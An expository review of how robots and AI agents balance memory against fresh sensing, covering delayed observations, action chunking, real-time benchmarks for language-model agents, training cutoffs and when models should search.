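Suppose the robot has a perfect camera and needs to know the gate's state exactly at every step, which takes one bit in total. Only the camera can detect new changes, so it must supply at least 0.14 bits. The other 0.86 bits can come from memory, the camera or both. With the motor, the camera must supply at least 0.72 bits, and memory can supply at most 0.28. Faster change thus limits how much sensing a larger memory can replace. If the camera is unreliable, some information is available only from memory, so the robot needs both memory and the camera.

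The best division is hard to find because, as Fox points out, an agent can use only the information it takes in and has no reason to take in information it won't use. A method that alternates between improving the rule for what to take in and the rule for what to do with it can therefore settle on a poor combination in which neither rule is worth changing alone. For example, it can leave a robot ignoring the gate and always taking the detour.

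In *Optimal Selective Attention in Reactive Agents*, Fox and Tishby (2015) study an agent without memory that is penalized for the mutual information between its observations and its actions. At some penalty weights, the best policy alternates between rules from one step to the next. An agent that follows such a policy has to keep track of time, which itself requires information.

### Learning without end

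*Continual Learning as Computationally Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Marklund and colleagues, 2023) proposes that a long-lived agent should aim for the highest average reward over an unlimited time, subject to a limit on computation. Because this limit also restricts how much information the agent can use, its regret usually never disappears. Most theories of learning instead assume that an agent gathers evidence about something fixed and eventually finishes, when its regret per step has fallen close to zero and further learning adds almost nothing. The paper argues that this assumption is wrong for a long-lived agent with limited computing power.

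An agent with this aim has to forget, which is harmful only if the forgotten information would have been useful again. Researchers often test continual learners on all their earlier tasks, which penalises them for forgetting tasks that will never return. A common alternative to continual learning is to train a new model from scratch at regular intervals. Kumar and colleagues give the example of a system that predicts electricity prices and is rebuilt every month from the last twelve months of data. Rebuilding keeps the model fairly current, but it wastes the computation that went into the old model, and the system can never learn a skill that requires more than a year of data.

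An agent with limited memory can benefit from learning forever, even if the world's laws never change. Suppose a robot cycles through ten yards, making 100 trips in each before moving on. Each yard has a gate that is always open or always closed, and half of the gates are open. The robot can remember only one gate. The best single rule for all the yards is to always take the detour, which loses an average of 2 per trip. If the robot instead tries the gate on its first trip in each yard and replaces its memory with the result, it loses an average of 5 on that trip and nothing on the next 99, or 0.05 per trip. It keeps losing this much because it has to relearn each gate when it returns, whereas a robot that could remember all ten gates would lose nothing after its first round.

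### How much trained robots depend on their sensors

Krishna, Hu and Jayaraman (2025), in *The Value of Sensory Information to a Robot*, measured how much performance trained policies lose when they act without new observations. They used seven simulated tasks, including swinging up a pole, catching a ball in a cup and threading a needle. Some policies came from TD-MPC2, which plans with a learned world model, and others from Diffusion Policy, which learns from demonstrations. Both produce a sequence of future actions from one observation, so the robot can carry out h of them before it takes another.

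For a robot in state s, the value of sensing over the next h steps is

VoSI(s, h) = reward with sensing at every step − reward with h blind steps and then sensing at every step

Both rewards are averages over simulated runs to the end of the task. Krishna and colleagues also measured the share of reward that each policy lost over a whole task when the agent looked only every h steps.

Most policies did as well with one observation every five steps as with constant sensing. In three tasks with a robot arm, including the needle task, a single observation at the start was almost enough. When sensing did matter, it was often only for a short time. In one run of the ball task, the observation at step 20 was critical, but later ones were worth nothing because the ball was by then certain to land in the cup. In a task where the agent pushed a T-shaped block, the loss grew gradually with each step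 taken without sensing, because small errors at each contact added up.

Much of this is due to the simulators. In the main tests, the sensors were perfect and the same action in the same state always had the same result. A robot with a perfect model could then calculate everything that follows from its first observation, so it would never need to look again. Real policies have imperfect models, and looking makes up for their errors. Krishna and colleagues confirmed this in a small grid world, where sensing became more valuable when they made the robot's movements less reliable or its model less accurate.

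Better training should therefore reduce the need to sense, and it did on two tasks where Krishna and colleagues compared versions of TD-MPC2 from different stages of training. The later versions lost a smaller share of their reward when they sensed less often, as did versions with larger networks. The choice of baseline affects this comparison, because a beginner has less reward to lose. On the block-pushing task, the beginner scored 26 with constant sensing and the expert scored 67. When both were measured against the expert's score, the expert still did better at low sensing rates, although this doesn't show that it lost less reward.

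Two further tests came closer to real conditions. When the pole-swinging robot estimated its position from camera images, with errors of up to 5 centimetres and 2 degrees, any reduction in sensing lowered its performance. With exact readings, it could sense a tenth as often with little loss of performance. In the other, a simulated four-legged robot used a depth camera to climb crates and succeeded in 79% of attempts when its images were current. For crates higher than 20 centimetres, an up-to-date image was critical just before the climb but added little once a foot was on the crate. For crates lower than 15 centimetres, old images were good enough.

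None of these tests changed the world after training, so they do not show that experts still need less sensing when the environment changes. An expert needs few observations because its model is accurate, so a change that makes the model wrong should remove that advantage. The grid world comes closest to testing this, but its inaccurate models mixed the true law with random movement. This made their predictions vaguer than the true law's, whereas an outdated model can give high probability to the wrong outcome, which usually does more harm.

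Sensing schedules have the same problem. In the grid world, Krishna and colleagues used the measured values to decide how long the robot could go without looking. At most sensing rates, the robot did better on this schedule than when it looked at regular intervals. But the values came from 1,000 simulated runs for each state and length of blind period, all under the original dynamics. If the dynamics change, the schedule goes out of date along with the model, and its longest blind periods will come in the situations that used to be the most predictable.

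## What happens when the world moves while the agent looks and thinks

Capturing an image, sending it, analysing it and carrying out the decision all take time, so even a fresh observation is old by the time the robot's action takes effect. The calculations so far mostly leave out this delay.

### From the camera to the gate

Black, Galliker and Levine (2025), in *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies*, measured part of this delay on two-armed robots that do household tasks. On a wheeled robot, the delay averaged 139 milliseconds: 97 for the neural network that chose the actions, 21 for the connection to the computer that ran it, 11 for resizing the images and 10 for everything else. These robots need a new command every 20 milliseconds, so they need about six before the network has responded to an image.

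This breakdown omits the camera's own delay, and *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) also leaves it out, for simplicity. *World Action Models in Real Time* (2026) counts all the time from image capture until the command is sent. It notes that this total varies from moment to moment with network traffic, GPU load and the number of queued commands.

Suppose the robot knows nothing about the gate's present state. As before, it loses 10 if it finds the gate shut and 4 if it takes the detour while the gate is open. Always taking the detour loses 2 per trip on average, so a perfect, instant look is worth 2. If the picture is d steps old when the robot reaches the gate, the gate's state has changed with probability q = (1 − 0.96ᵈ)/2. A robot that follows the picture loses an average of 10q when the picture showed an open gate and 4q when it showed a shut one, or 7q overall.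 The look is therefore worth 2 − 7q. Once q reaches about 0.29, the look is worth nothing, because the detour is the better choice whatever the picture showed.

| Age of the picture on arrival (steps) | 0 | 1 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 21 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of the look | 2 | 1.86 | 1.35 | 0.83 | 0.40 | 0 |

Now suppose that capturing a picture takes one step, transmitting it takes one and driving to the gate takes two. A quick analysis takes one more step but misreads one picture in ten, which makes the look worth 0.78. A slow analysis never misreads a picture. If it takes six steps, the look is worth 0.83, slightly more than with the quick analysis. If it takes seven, the look is worth only 0.73, and if it takes seventeen, the look is worth nothing. With the motor fitted, even a perfect picture is worthless once it is two steps old, so this robot could not use its camera.

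### Predicting the moment of action

Agents usually compensate for this delay with a short-range model that predicts, from the latest observation, what the world will be like when the action takes effect. If a gate changes at random, the model can only estimate how likely the gate is to still be as the robot observed it.

Prediction helps much more when the movement is regular. Suppose the gate takes ten steps to slide shut, and two pictures in a row show that it is closing and already half shut. A robot that arrives five steps later can expect to find it shut. The pictures show the gate's position and direction, and the model supplies how long it takes to close. With a better model, the robot can tolerate a longer delay, and with a more recent picture, it doesn't have to predict as far ahead.

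The robot also needs an accurate estimate of its own delay. If it underestimates the delay by a tenth of a second, it will misplace a pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second by 14 centimetres. Black and colleagues' method uses the longest of the last ten delays as a conservative estimate of the next one.

### Several actions from one observation

Many robot policies produce a sequence of actions from each observation, a practice called action chunking. Control within a chunk is open-loop, meaning that the robot doesn't use new observations to adjust the actions. The network that Black and colleagues used outputs 50 actions, one second's worth, and the robot normally carries out 25 of them before it switches to a new chunk. With a delay of six steps, the robot takes the first of these 25 actions 0.12 seconds after the observation and the last 0.6 seconds after it.

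These policies learn by imitating human demonstrations. A small error takes the robot into a situation slightly unlike any in the demonstrations, where its next error is likely to be larger. A policy that decides once every 25 steps has fewer chances to make such errors, which is a common explanation of why chunking helps. Liu, Hamid and colleagues (2024) doubt this explanation in *Bidirectional Decoding*, because the robot also cannot correct an error within a chunk. They suggest instead that chunking helps by keeping the robot's behaviour consistent. What people do next often depends on something the current picture doesn't show, such as how long they have already paused or which way they have chosen to go round an obstacle. A chunk preserves such a choice until the chunk ends.

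Suppose, for example, that a demonstrator always pauses for five steps before picking something up. A policy that sees only the present position cannot count the steps. If it moves on with probability 0.2 at each step, it stays for five steps on average, but one time in five it moves on at the first opportunity, and one time in nine it is still there after ten steps. If it always takes the most likely action, which is to stay, it never moves again. A policy that outputs the whole pause as one chunk avoids these problems.

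Liu and colleagues tested policies on a line of eleven positions, where the demonstrator paused in the middle. When every move succeeded, a policy that carried out ten actions per observation reproduced the pauses exactly. When 40% of moves failed, looking after every action gave the best match, and at 20% the best chunk length was five. Their second test used a simulated robot that pushes a T-shaped block, with noise added to its movements:

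| Success rate (%) | No noise | Moderate noise | Strong noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| No new look during a chunk | 64.0 | 26.9 | 13.0 |
| New look at every step | 48.9 | 38.3 | 29.5 |
| New look at every step, with bidirectional decoding | 54.4 | 45.3 | 31.7 |

Without noise, looking more often made this policy worse. Free information cannot hurt an agent that makes the best use of it, but this policy draws a new plan at random after every look, and successive plans may conflict. For example, one plan may go left around an obstacle and the next right, and averaging the two could send the robot into the obstacle.

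### Making successive plans fit together

Bidirectional decoding, Liu and colleagues' own method, draws many candidate plans at every step, typically 16 or 32. It favors candidates that are close to the previous plan, and those that resemble the output of the fully trained policy more than that of an early, half-trained version. In a real-world test where a robot had to grasp a cup that somebody was pulling on a string, it succeeded about twice as often as the alternatives over 20 attempts per method. It makes plans more consistent but adds delay, roughly doubling the computing time from 13 to 26 milliseconds in one test. In the still version of the block task, a robot that didn't look during a chunk remained the better choice.

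In Black and colleagues' real-time chunking, the network computes the next chunk of actions while the robot is still carrying out the current one. With a delay of six steps, the first six actions of the new chunk will arrive too late to use. The algorithm sets these to the actions the robot will already be carrying out and fills in the rest to match, much as image software fills a hole in a photograph. It pulls the next 19 actions towards the old plan, with steadily decreasing strength, and leaves the last 25 free. In effect it predicts the robot's own movement up to the moment of action, but it makes no explicit forecast of anything else in the scene.

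In simulated throwing, catching and balancing tasks, this method performed best as the delay rose from zero to four steps, half the length of a chunk. On real robots, Black and colleagues ran 480 trials of six tasks, such as folding shirts and lighting a candle with a match. With this method, an extra delay of 100 or 200 milliseconds did not reduce how much the robot got done per minute. A robot that stopped between chunks to wait for the network slowed down steadily as the delay grew. Two methods that average overlapping plans made the arms shake enough at these delays to trigger the robot's protective stop.

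But shirts, cables and dishes mostly stay where they are while the robot computes its next actions, so an image of them that is 200 milliseconds older is usually still accurate. The real-world results therefore show that delay need not make a robot slow or jerky, but not that the robot can keep up with a moving target. *Real-Time Execution with Autoregressive Policies* (2026) also notes that an unbroken stream of actions does not guarantee success. *FutureRTC* (2026) addresses the remaining gap between the moment the network's input describes and the moment its actions run. It bases each chunk of actions on a prediction of the later moment.

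### The same city, paused and running

General-purpose AI models that take in images and text take seconds to make a decision. Most tests of such agents pause the simulated world until the model answers, which hides the effect of this delay. *RT-SAFE* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) tested that effect by having eight models steer a delivery agent through a simulated city with pedestrians, traffic and hazards such as patches of oil. At each decision, the model received recent images and chose one of 16 actions, which were moves, turns and waits. Each model covered the same 36 routes twice, once with the city paused during each decision and once with it running, which gives 288 matched pairs.

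| Average over eight models | Paused | Running |
|---|---|---|
| Trips that reached the destination | 91.3% | 94.1% |
| Trips completed without any safety event | 19.8% | 0.7% |
| Collisions per trip | 3.3 | 40.7 |
| of these, while the model was deciding | 0 | 34.3 |
| of these, while the agent was acting | 3.3 | 6.4 |

With the city running, only two of the 288 trips were free of collisions, hazards and traffic violations, a problem the completion rate does not show.

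These figures combine two effects of delay. The first is exposure while the agent thinks. The agents made about 60 decisions per trip and took about 19 seconds over each, so they spent roughly 19 minutes of every trip standing in the street, and most of the collisions happened then. The second is staleness, when the agent acts on an old picture. Collisions during actions nearly doubled in the running city, but the agents also made more decisions there, so the increase per decision was about 50%. This increase occurred even though the agents took shorter steps, which may have been a response to the running city's instructions advising caution.

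The twelvefold increase in collisions is a rough figure, because the simulator can count one long contact several times. The change in the models' order is harder to dismiss:

| Model | Seconds per response (running) | Collisions, paused | Collisions, running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 5.2 | 4.5 | 20.9 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 5.8 | 3.3 | 18.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7.7 | 2.5 | 29.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10.2 | 5.4 | 36.8 |
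| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 12.6 | 2.8 | 33.0 |
| Inkling | 31.2 | 1.2 | 36.6 |
| Grok 4.6 | 38.2 | 2.7 | 78.4 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash Vision | 42.8 | 4.0 | 71.0 |

Inkling, a model from Thinking Machines Lab, was the safest in the paused city and fifth in the running one. Grok fell from third to last, and Sonnet rose from seventh to second. The rank correlation between collisions in the two tests is −0.05, so the paused test is almost no help in predicting the order in the running city. Response time predicts that order far better, with a rank correlation of 0.88. Models next to each other in the table could easily swap places, though. When Xu and colleagues repeated eight of the routes with different random pedestrians, the standard deviation for Inkling and DeepSeek was about a third of their average.

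More reasoning led to somewhat better choices but more collisions overall, because the models spent longer in the street while deciding. When Xu and colleagues raised the models' reasoning effort from the default to the highest setting they tested, collisions while the models were acting fell slightly, from 6.4 to 5.9 per trip, but collisions while they were thinking rose from 34.3 to 56.1. Fable advanced 11% further per decision but took nine times as long to decide.

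Training can reduce collisions. Xu and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train a small model on recorded trips, with a fixed delay of three seconds per decision. On new maps it had 2.0 collisions per 100 metres, compared with 17.8 for the untrained model and 6.7 for one trained to imitate an expert. The imitation-trained model also showed the hesitation problem. At crossings with signals, it gave waiting a slightly higher probability than moving, so when it always took the most likely action, it sometimes waited forever. It completed only 34% of trips this way, compared with 88% when it sampled actions according to their probabilities.

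### Games that do not wait

Wen, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Real-Time Reasoning Agents in Evolving Environments*, used three simple games to separate the effect of time pressure from that of difficulty. They measured time in tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces, so the results don't depend on hardware speed. One agent reasoned at length and then carried out its plan, and its average score fell from 0.92 to 0.05 as the time per game step shrank from 32,000 tokens to 4,000. In one game of Snake, it steered the snake into a wall because the snake had moved while the agent was planning. Time pressure didn't hurt a second agent, which answered briefly at every step, but its score fell from 0.89 to 0.15 as the games got harder.

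The proposed remedy, AgileThinker, runs two models side by side. One keeps planning, and the other picks an action at every step from the latest observation and the planner's output so far. Its score fell only from 0.90 to 0.58 under the same time pressure. The plan is a stored model that is always slightly out of date, and the second model corrects it with current observations. *LLMs are General Asynchronous Agents* (2026) describes a similar arrangement for playing the video game Doom. The agent kept the gains from reasoning and reacted much faster than one that thinks before each action.

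These clocks can be very slow by everyday standards. At the speed Wen and colleagues measured, generating 4,000 tokens takes more than three minutes. *ROAR* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) used a shooting game that advances every 250 or 40 milliseconds. Gemini 3.1 Pro needed about 3.2 seconds per decision, even without extended reasoning. On a cooperative task, it scored 0.78 when the game waited for it, 0.13 at the slower speed and 0.04 at the faster one. A simple rule-based program scored 0.33 or 0.34 in all three conditions.

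Much of Gemini's drop comes from inactivity. The character stands still between decisions, and at the faster speed the model acts in only about one step out of 80. Shooting accuracy is a better measure of staleness because it counts only shots fired, and it fell from 0.82 to 0.23. Wang and colleagues also gave the model a memory and several rounds of reasoning. These additions raised its score when the game paused for each decision but lowered it at the faster speed.

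### Training a model to reason against the clock

AgileThinker fixes in advance how much time goes to planning and how much to reacting. In *Learning to Reason in Real-Time* (November 26, 2026), Schneider, Schneider and colleagues instead trained a single model to decide when to stop thinking. They used reinforcement learning on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, in versions of Frogger and Snake, and combined three changes to the usual training.

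First, the game keeps running while the model reasons, so slow answers lose reward. Second, each new state of the game enters the model's context in the middle of its reasoning, whereas a model usually receives no new input until it has acted. Third, the game speeds up gradually during training, from 1,600 tokens per game step to 50. The allowance shrinks by about a fifth after every 40 of the 640 training steps.

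| Average reward in Snake, on the trained tasks | 200 tokens per step | 100 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained in a paused game | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| Trained in a running game | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| With new observations during reasoning | 0.94 | 0.57 | 0.60 |
| With a gradually faster clock as well | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.85 |

The new observations helped most when the model had enough time to use them. When it had less time, they helped little until it had also trained with the clock that gradually sped up.

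Schneider and colleagues then examined how the models failed on a Frogger task not used in training. At 50 tokens per step, the model trained in a paused game lost every time because a car hit the frog before it had moved. A model trained to answer within a fixed budget always moved in time, but it moved into danger in 76% of games and won 24%. Their own model won 69% of games, was too slow in 19%, and chose badly in 12%. At 400 tokens per step, the fixed-budget model won 97% and theirs won 95%, so learning when to stop helps mainly when time is short.

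The evidence comes from one small model and two board-like games. The clock counts only the tokens the model writes, so reading new observations takes no time, though it would on a real robot. Training also speeds up the world gradually, so a robot would have to do that part in simulation, where the trainer can set the pace.

### What the simulated clocks leave out

Pausing the world while an agent thinks is fair when the real task would also wait, as much programming work does. But tasks on a computer can also change while the agent is thinking. *Async-RBench* (Zeng, Ou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 200 tasks in which helper programs report back while the main agent keeps working, sometimes after the task's state has changed. All nine agents completed fewer tasks this way than when the reports arrived in batches. Telling three of them to rebuild their plan after every report helped only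 a little.

The designers of a running simulation must still decide, among other things, what the agent does while it thinks. In Wang and colleagues' game, the agent stands still. *System1-Arena* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) has a real-time mode for driving, drone and video-game tasks in which the agent continues its previous action. A car that continues its last action may leave the road, and one that stops suddenly may cause a crash. The same models can rank differently depending on what the designers choose.

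Xu and colleagues' simulated city has no fast controller to move the agent out of the way while the model is computing its answer, although a real delivery robot would normally have one. Its pedestrians also don't step around a robot that is standing still, as many real ones would. Both omissions probably make the collision figures too high. Leaving out camera and motor delays has the opposite effect. In the simulation, producing the camera image takes no time, and a move starts as soon as the program has processed the answer. The response times also include delays from the service through which each model ran, so a faster connection could change the models' ranking again even with the same models.

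## Training knowledge and live search in language models

A language model's weights are a stored model of the text its developers trained it on. That text ends at a date called the training cutoff, and the weights contain nothing about later events. Search engines, document stores and other tools act as sensors that supply current text, but using them takes time and tokens and incurs fees. While the robot at the gate has one changing fact to follow, a language model holds millions that change at very different rates, and which one matters becomes clear only when a user asks a question.

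### Cutoffs that differ by subject

Developers usually publish a single cutoff date, but a model's knowledge rarely ends at one date. Anthropic says that Claude Haiku 4.5's training data ends in July 2025 and its reliable knowledge ends in February 2025. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for programs that check citations, notes that the gap between what was in a model's training data and what the model reliably recalls matters as much as the cutoff. A model's knowledge can also extend a few months past the stated date, so *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (2025) treats only the release date as a strict limit.

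*Dated Data* (2024) measured an "effective cutoff" for each source a model learned from, and found that it often differed greatly from the model's published cutoff. New crawls of the web contain a lot of old text, and filters miss some duplicates, so old versions of a page can outnumber the latest one. A model with a published cutoff of 2023 might therefore give tax advice based on 2022 rules.

In *LLMLagBench*, Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues (2025) asked models 1,713 questions about unpredictable news events from 2021 to 2025 and scored each answer from 0 to 2. Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 1.25 for events before February 2023, 0.93 for events from then to December 2024, and 0.05 for later ones. The second drop fits Anthropic's stated cutoff of January 2025, but the first came almost two years earlier. The first drop may mark the end of one stage of training, and some of it may be caution, because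 the share of questions the model declined to answer rose from 29% to 47%. The scores of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b dropped for events from September 2023, ten months before its stated cutoff, and when asked for its cutoff the model gave September 2021.

*FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with 200 multiple-choice questions on financial facts for each month from January 2023 to September 2026. The paper dates a model's boundary to the month in which its accuracy reaches a new, lower level. For Claude Haiku 5.5 this was June 2026, which matches Anthropic's stated cutoff. The boundary varied by subject, falling in March for questions about market movements, June for industries and supply chains, and August for economic data and policy. These dates are provisional because the questions stop soon after them. GPT-5.6 Sol's boundary was also June 2026, four months after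 its stated cutoff.

### How accuracy falls after training

After the cutoff, new events happen that the model knows nothing about, and some of the facts it learned correctly go out of date.

Language models' knowledge of events drops quickly for recent ones. *TiEBe* (2025) found that models recalled events from 2015 to 2022 about equally well but did much worse on events from 2023 onward. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol for the quarterly earnings per share of 50 large American companies. It correctly answered 87% of questions about results published before its knowledge began to decline and 31% of those about results published after its knowledge boundary. The later questions were somewhat harder, since an older model also scored 9 percentage points lower on them. Sol still got 31% right partly because Li and colleagues accepted answers within 10% of the true figure, and earnings are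 often easy to guess that closely.

Facts that were true at the training cutoff become outdated one at a time. If chief executives stay for seven years on average and leave at random times, a name that was correct at the cutoff has a 13% chance of being wrong a year later.

A model can be wrong from the start about a fact that changed shortly before its training cutoff, because most of its training text predates the change. *Asking For An Old Friend* (2026) gives this as the reason models often repeat outdated medical findings. In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) tested 12 models on medical recommendations that later evidence had overturned. All 12 were nearly perfect on reversals from long before training. On recent reversals, Claude Opus 4.5 was right 87% of the time and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B was right 61% of the time. The recent questions may also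 have been harder.

Some measured declines in accuracy depend on how the questions are written. *Test of Time* (2025) used a language model to write questions from scientific papers published over 26 months, and found no decline after the cutoff in eight leading models. Rephrasing existing questions with a language model also removed declines reported by other researchers. This may be partly because models can work out some of the answers by reasoning. But language models also wrote many of the questions in *FinCutBench*, and accuracy still fell on them, so the method of writing does not explain every decline.

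Pęzik and colleagues also recorded how often models declined to answer questions about events after their cutoff. Gemini 2.5 Flash declined to answer 99% of these questions, Gemma 3 27B 46% and the smaller Gemma 3 4B 13%. Like the robot that detects gaps in its knowledge, a model that declines has a reason to look for current information.

### What search adds

Researchers have used FreshQA, a set of questions with changing answers, since the early days of search-equipped models. *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (Hu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) combined FreshQA's fast-changing questions with harder ones from other sets, including SealQA, whose writers kept revising each question until leading models failed it.

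| Correct answers (%) | FreshQA, from memory | FreshQA, with search | SealQA, from memory | SealQA, with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 26.5 | 34.7 | 4.7 | 9.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.9 | 79.6 | 15.6 | 32.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 57.1 | 75.5 | 15.6 | 56.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 69.4 | 85.7 | 29.7 | 54.7 |

Every FreshQA score is a multiple of 1/49, so the sample was probably 49 questions, and one answer changes a score by about two percentage points. The reference answers also contained errors. Of the errors Hu and colleagues found, 76% arose because the true answer had changed.

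Search is most useful for facts that change quickly, as the value-of-information rule predicts. In *SealQA* (2025), search raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 1.6% to 17.2% on fast-changing facts and from 18.0% to 24.3% on slow-changing ones, but lowered it from 21.5% to 17.7% on facts that never change. The gain can be far larger when the question is simple and the fact has certainly changed. For *Retrieved but Not Read* (2026), Walters, Chen and Toni collected 225 facts that changed after February 16, 2026, most of them about sports, finance, people and medicines. Excluding questions it declined to answer, GPT-5.6 Luna was right 23.3% of the time from memory and 93.5% with search.

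For stable facts, an old search index can work about as well as a new one. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, gave six models a 2018 or 2025 copy of Wikipedia to search. On answerable questions, average accuracy was 71.1% with the old copy and 71.4% with the new one.

### Updating the weights instead

Developers could keep a model current by continuing to train it on new text. Pęzik and colleagues explain that developers rarely do this between releases because it is impractical for large models and can cause catastrophic forgetting, in which new training damages older knowledge and skills. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) also cites a 2022 study in which further training on newer text recovered only some of the lost performance across eight tasks, and a 2021 study which found that using larger models did not by itself solve the problem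 of ageing.

*AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) cites evidence that models learn unfamiliar facts slowly during fine-tuning, the later stage of training on example answers, and that intensive training on such facts can make a model invent answers more often. The model's developers therefore aim to put broad, stable knowledge in the weights and leave rare or fast-changing facts to search. Stored knowledge also helps the model write good search queries, so a model that relied on search for everything would search badly.

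Updating a model has a one-time cost that is spread over all later questions, whereas each search adds its own cost. Xie and colleagues measure the cost of search in units of one generated token, counting each input token as a quarter of a unit and each search call as 500 units. Search doubled the average cost of a correct response across nine models, from 382 to 765 units.

Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as generating one, so updating a model on 10 billion tokens of new text takes roughly as much as generating 30 billion tokens. Search uses about that much extra computation over 78 million correct responses, which a large service can produce quickly. Computation alone therefore doesn't rule out frequent updates. But this estimate leaves out repeating the later stages of training, testing the new version and restoring knowledge lost in the update. An updated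 model also starts going out of date immediately, so a weekly update would still miss this morning's news.

### Deciding whether to search

*Search Wisely* (2025) defines two errors. A model over-searches if it looks up something it could have answered from its own knowledge and the text it already had. It under-searches if it answers without looking and gets the answer wrong. To measure over-searching, the researchers rewind an agent to the moment before each search, instruct it to answer from its own knowledge, and see whether it can.

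Xie and colleagues tested over-searching with 1,188 questions, half of them unanswerable, such as "How many eggs do tigers lay?" With search, models correctly answered an average of 68.8% of the answerable questions, up from 55.5%, but declined to answer 47.7% of the unanswerable ones, down from 54.7%. For o4-mini, most of the accuracy gain came from the first search, and accuracy stopped rising after about seven searches, while the cost kept growing. A "deep research" version of the same model used the equivalent of 38,900 tokens per correct response, about 220 times as many as GPT-4o-mini without search.

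Web pages mostly record what people know, so searching for something unknowable returns plenty of related text but rarely a statement that no answer exists. When the results contained only such statements or other signs that the question was unanswerable, models declined to answer about nine times in ten or more. Adding examples of good refusals to the prompt raised correct refusals across six models from 50.2% to 63.4% and cut the cost by a fifth, while accuracy on answerable questions fell by less than two points.

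Developers can also train a model to decide when to search. Search-R1, an earlier method, rewards a model for correct final answers, and the resulting agents search too much. Penalizing each search makes them search too little, according to *AdaSearch* (2025), which instead trains a model to reason explicitly about whether it needs to search. *From Search to Decision* (2026) surveys methods in which the model also decides, after each result, whether to continue, rephrase the query, check a claim, try another source or stop.

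Another signal is the model's confidence in its own answer. *Search, Do not Guess* (2026) measured this confidence with a probe and found that it predicted correctness well. A large model had high confidence on more than 40% of the queries. Small models store less knowledge, and their performance fell more when they skipped searches because of high confidence, so the paper recommends that small models always search.

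Such probes detect missing knowledge better than outdated knowledge. The test questions came from HotpotQA, an older dataset of questions about facts that mostly stay the same. A model that learned a chief executive's name from thousands of pages will be confident of it, and will remain so after the executive resigns. To allow for this, the model has to combine its confidence with the date and how often facts of that kind change, as the robot does when it raises its uncertainty estimate for the gate over time.

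### Evidence that fails to change the answer

On August 8, 2026, GPT-5.6 Luna had to judge whether Alex Chriss was the chief executive of PayPal. Enrique Lores had taken over on March 1. Luna ran one search, received 18 results, opened none of them and confirmed the outdated claim, citing an old article on PayPal's website.

Walters and colleagues found that Luna answered 53.6% of its searches from the short extracts on the results page. In a controlled test of seven model set-ups, answers from extracts alone were outdated 6.4% of the time, compared with 1.3% when the model opened a page and cited it. The questions in the two groups may have differed, so the researchers also put the right page into the prompt. On 50 claims about footballers and other athletes, Gemma 4 31B endorsed the outdated claim 14 times when it had to find the page itself and never when it was given the page. Qwen3-8B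 improved less, from 16 errors to 8 in 49 attempts.

To examine the remaining cases, Walters and colleagues converted the network's intermediate states into scores for a player's old and new clubs. When Qwen3-8B failed, the new club scored higher in part of the upper layers, but the old club scored higher near the end, so the page had affected the computation without determining the answer. However, each prompt also stated the old club in a list of facts, so both the text and the weights supported the old answer.

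Agents that act in simulated homes make a similar mistake. *Seeing Isn't Believing* (Wang, Leong and colleagues, April 2026) gives an example in which an agent sees a knife on a table and then reasons that it still needs to find one. The paper attributes the mistake to belief inertia, a tendency to keep an expectation after an observation has contradicted it.

The researchers collected 100 such cases from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. For each case, they wrote a yes-or-no question about the fact the agent had overlooked and added it to the agent's history at three points: before the action that led to the observation, after the action but before its result, and after the result. They measured belief by how much more strongly the model favoured "yes" than "no", minus the same measure for the question without any history.

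Before acting, the agents leaned neither way about the outcome. After acting, they strongly believed in a wrong outcome. The observation moved this belief only slightly towards the truth, and on average it stayed wrong. When the researchers added a correct description of the surroundings to the history, the agents' beliefs became correct and they completed more of the tasks, which shows that they could use the information once it was stated plainly. The researchers chose cases in which the agent had ignored an observation, so the averages describe the failure but do not measure how often it happens.

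The proposed remedy, Estimate-Verify-Update, makes the agent write down what it expects an action to do, compare this with what it observes, and revise a short written description of the world. Averaged over three benchmarks, success rose by 6.8 percentage points on familiar kinds of task and 9.2 on unfamiliar ones. Most of this came from small models trained to follow the procedure, which gained 10.4 points on average, while prompting a large model to follow it added 3.3. On ALFWorld's unfamiliar tasks, the best trained agent's success rate rose from 70.8% to 79.1%, while that of DeepSeek V3.2 with a standard reasoning prompt rose from 47.6% to 49.8%.

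The procedure need not use more computation. In a test with a 3-billion-parameter model, average tokens per task fell from 1,213 to 893 because the written description replaced the full history. The procedure also succeeded more often than repeated reflection (49.8% against 46.3%) and used fewer reasoning tokens. Wang and colleagues suggest that a prediction gives the agent something definite to compare with the observation.

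### A simulator offered as a tool

An agent can also get information by consulting a better model than its own. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (January 2026), Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues gave nine vision-language models a simulator for trying out actions. The tasks included crossing a frozen lake without falling in, pushing boxes and moving objects with a robot arm. The simulator was an exact copy of the task's environment, so its predictions could not be stale or wrong.

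| | Tasks in which the agent used the simulator | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 21% | 47% | 48% |
| GPT-5-mini | 61% | 41% | 43% |
| GPT-4o | 18% | 40% | 36% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 99.6% | 35% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7% | 20% | 20% |

Six of the nine models did worse with the simulator available, and requiring its use lowered success further. GPT-5's success rate rose from 77% to 89% on the frozen lake but fell slightly in navigation. Some agents simulated the same actions repeatedly without making progress. Others simulated only the action they already favoured, so they could not use the simulator to find a better one.

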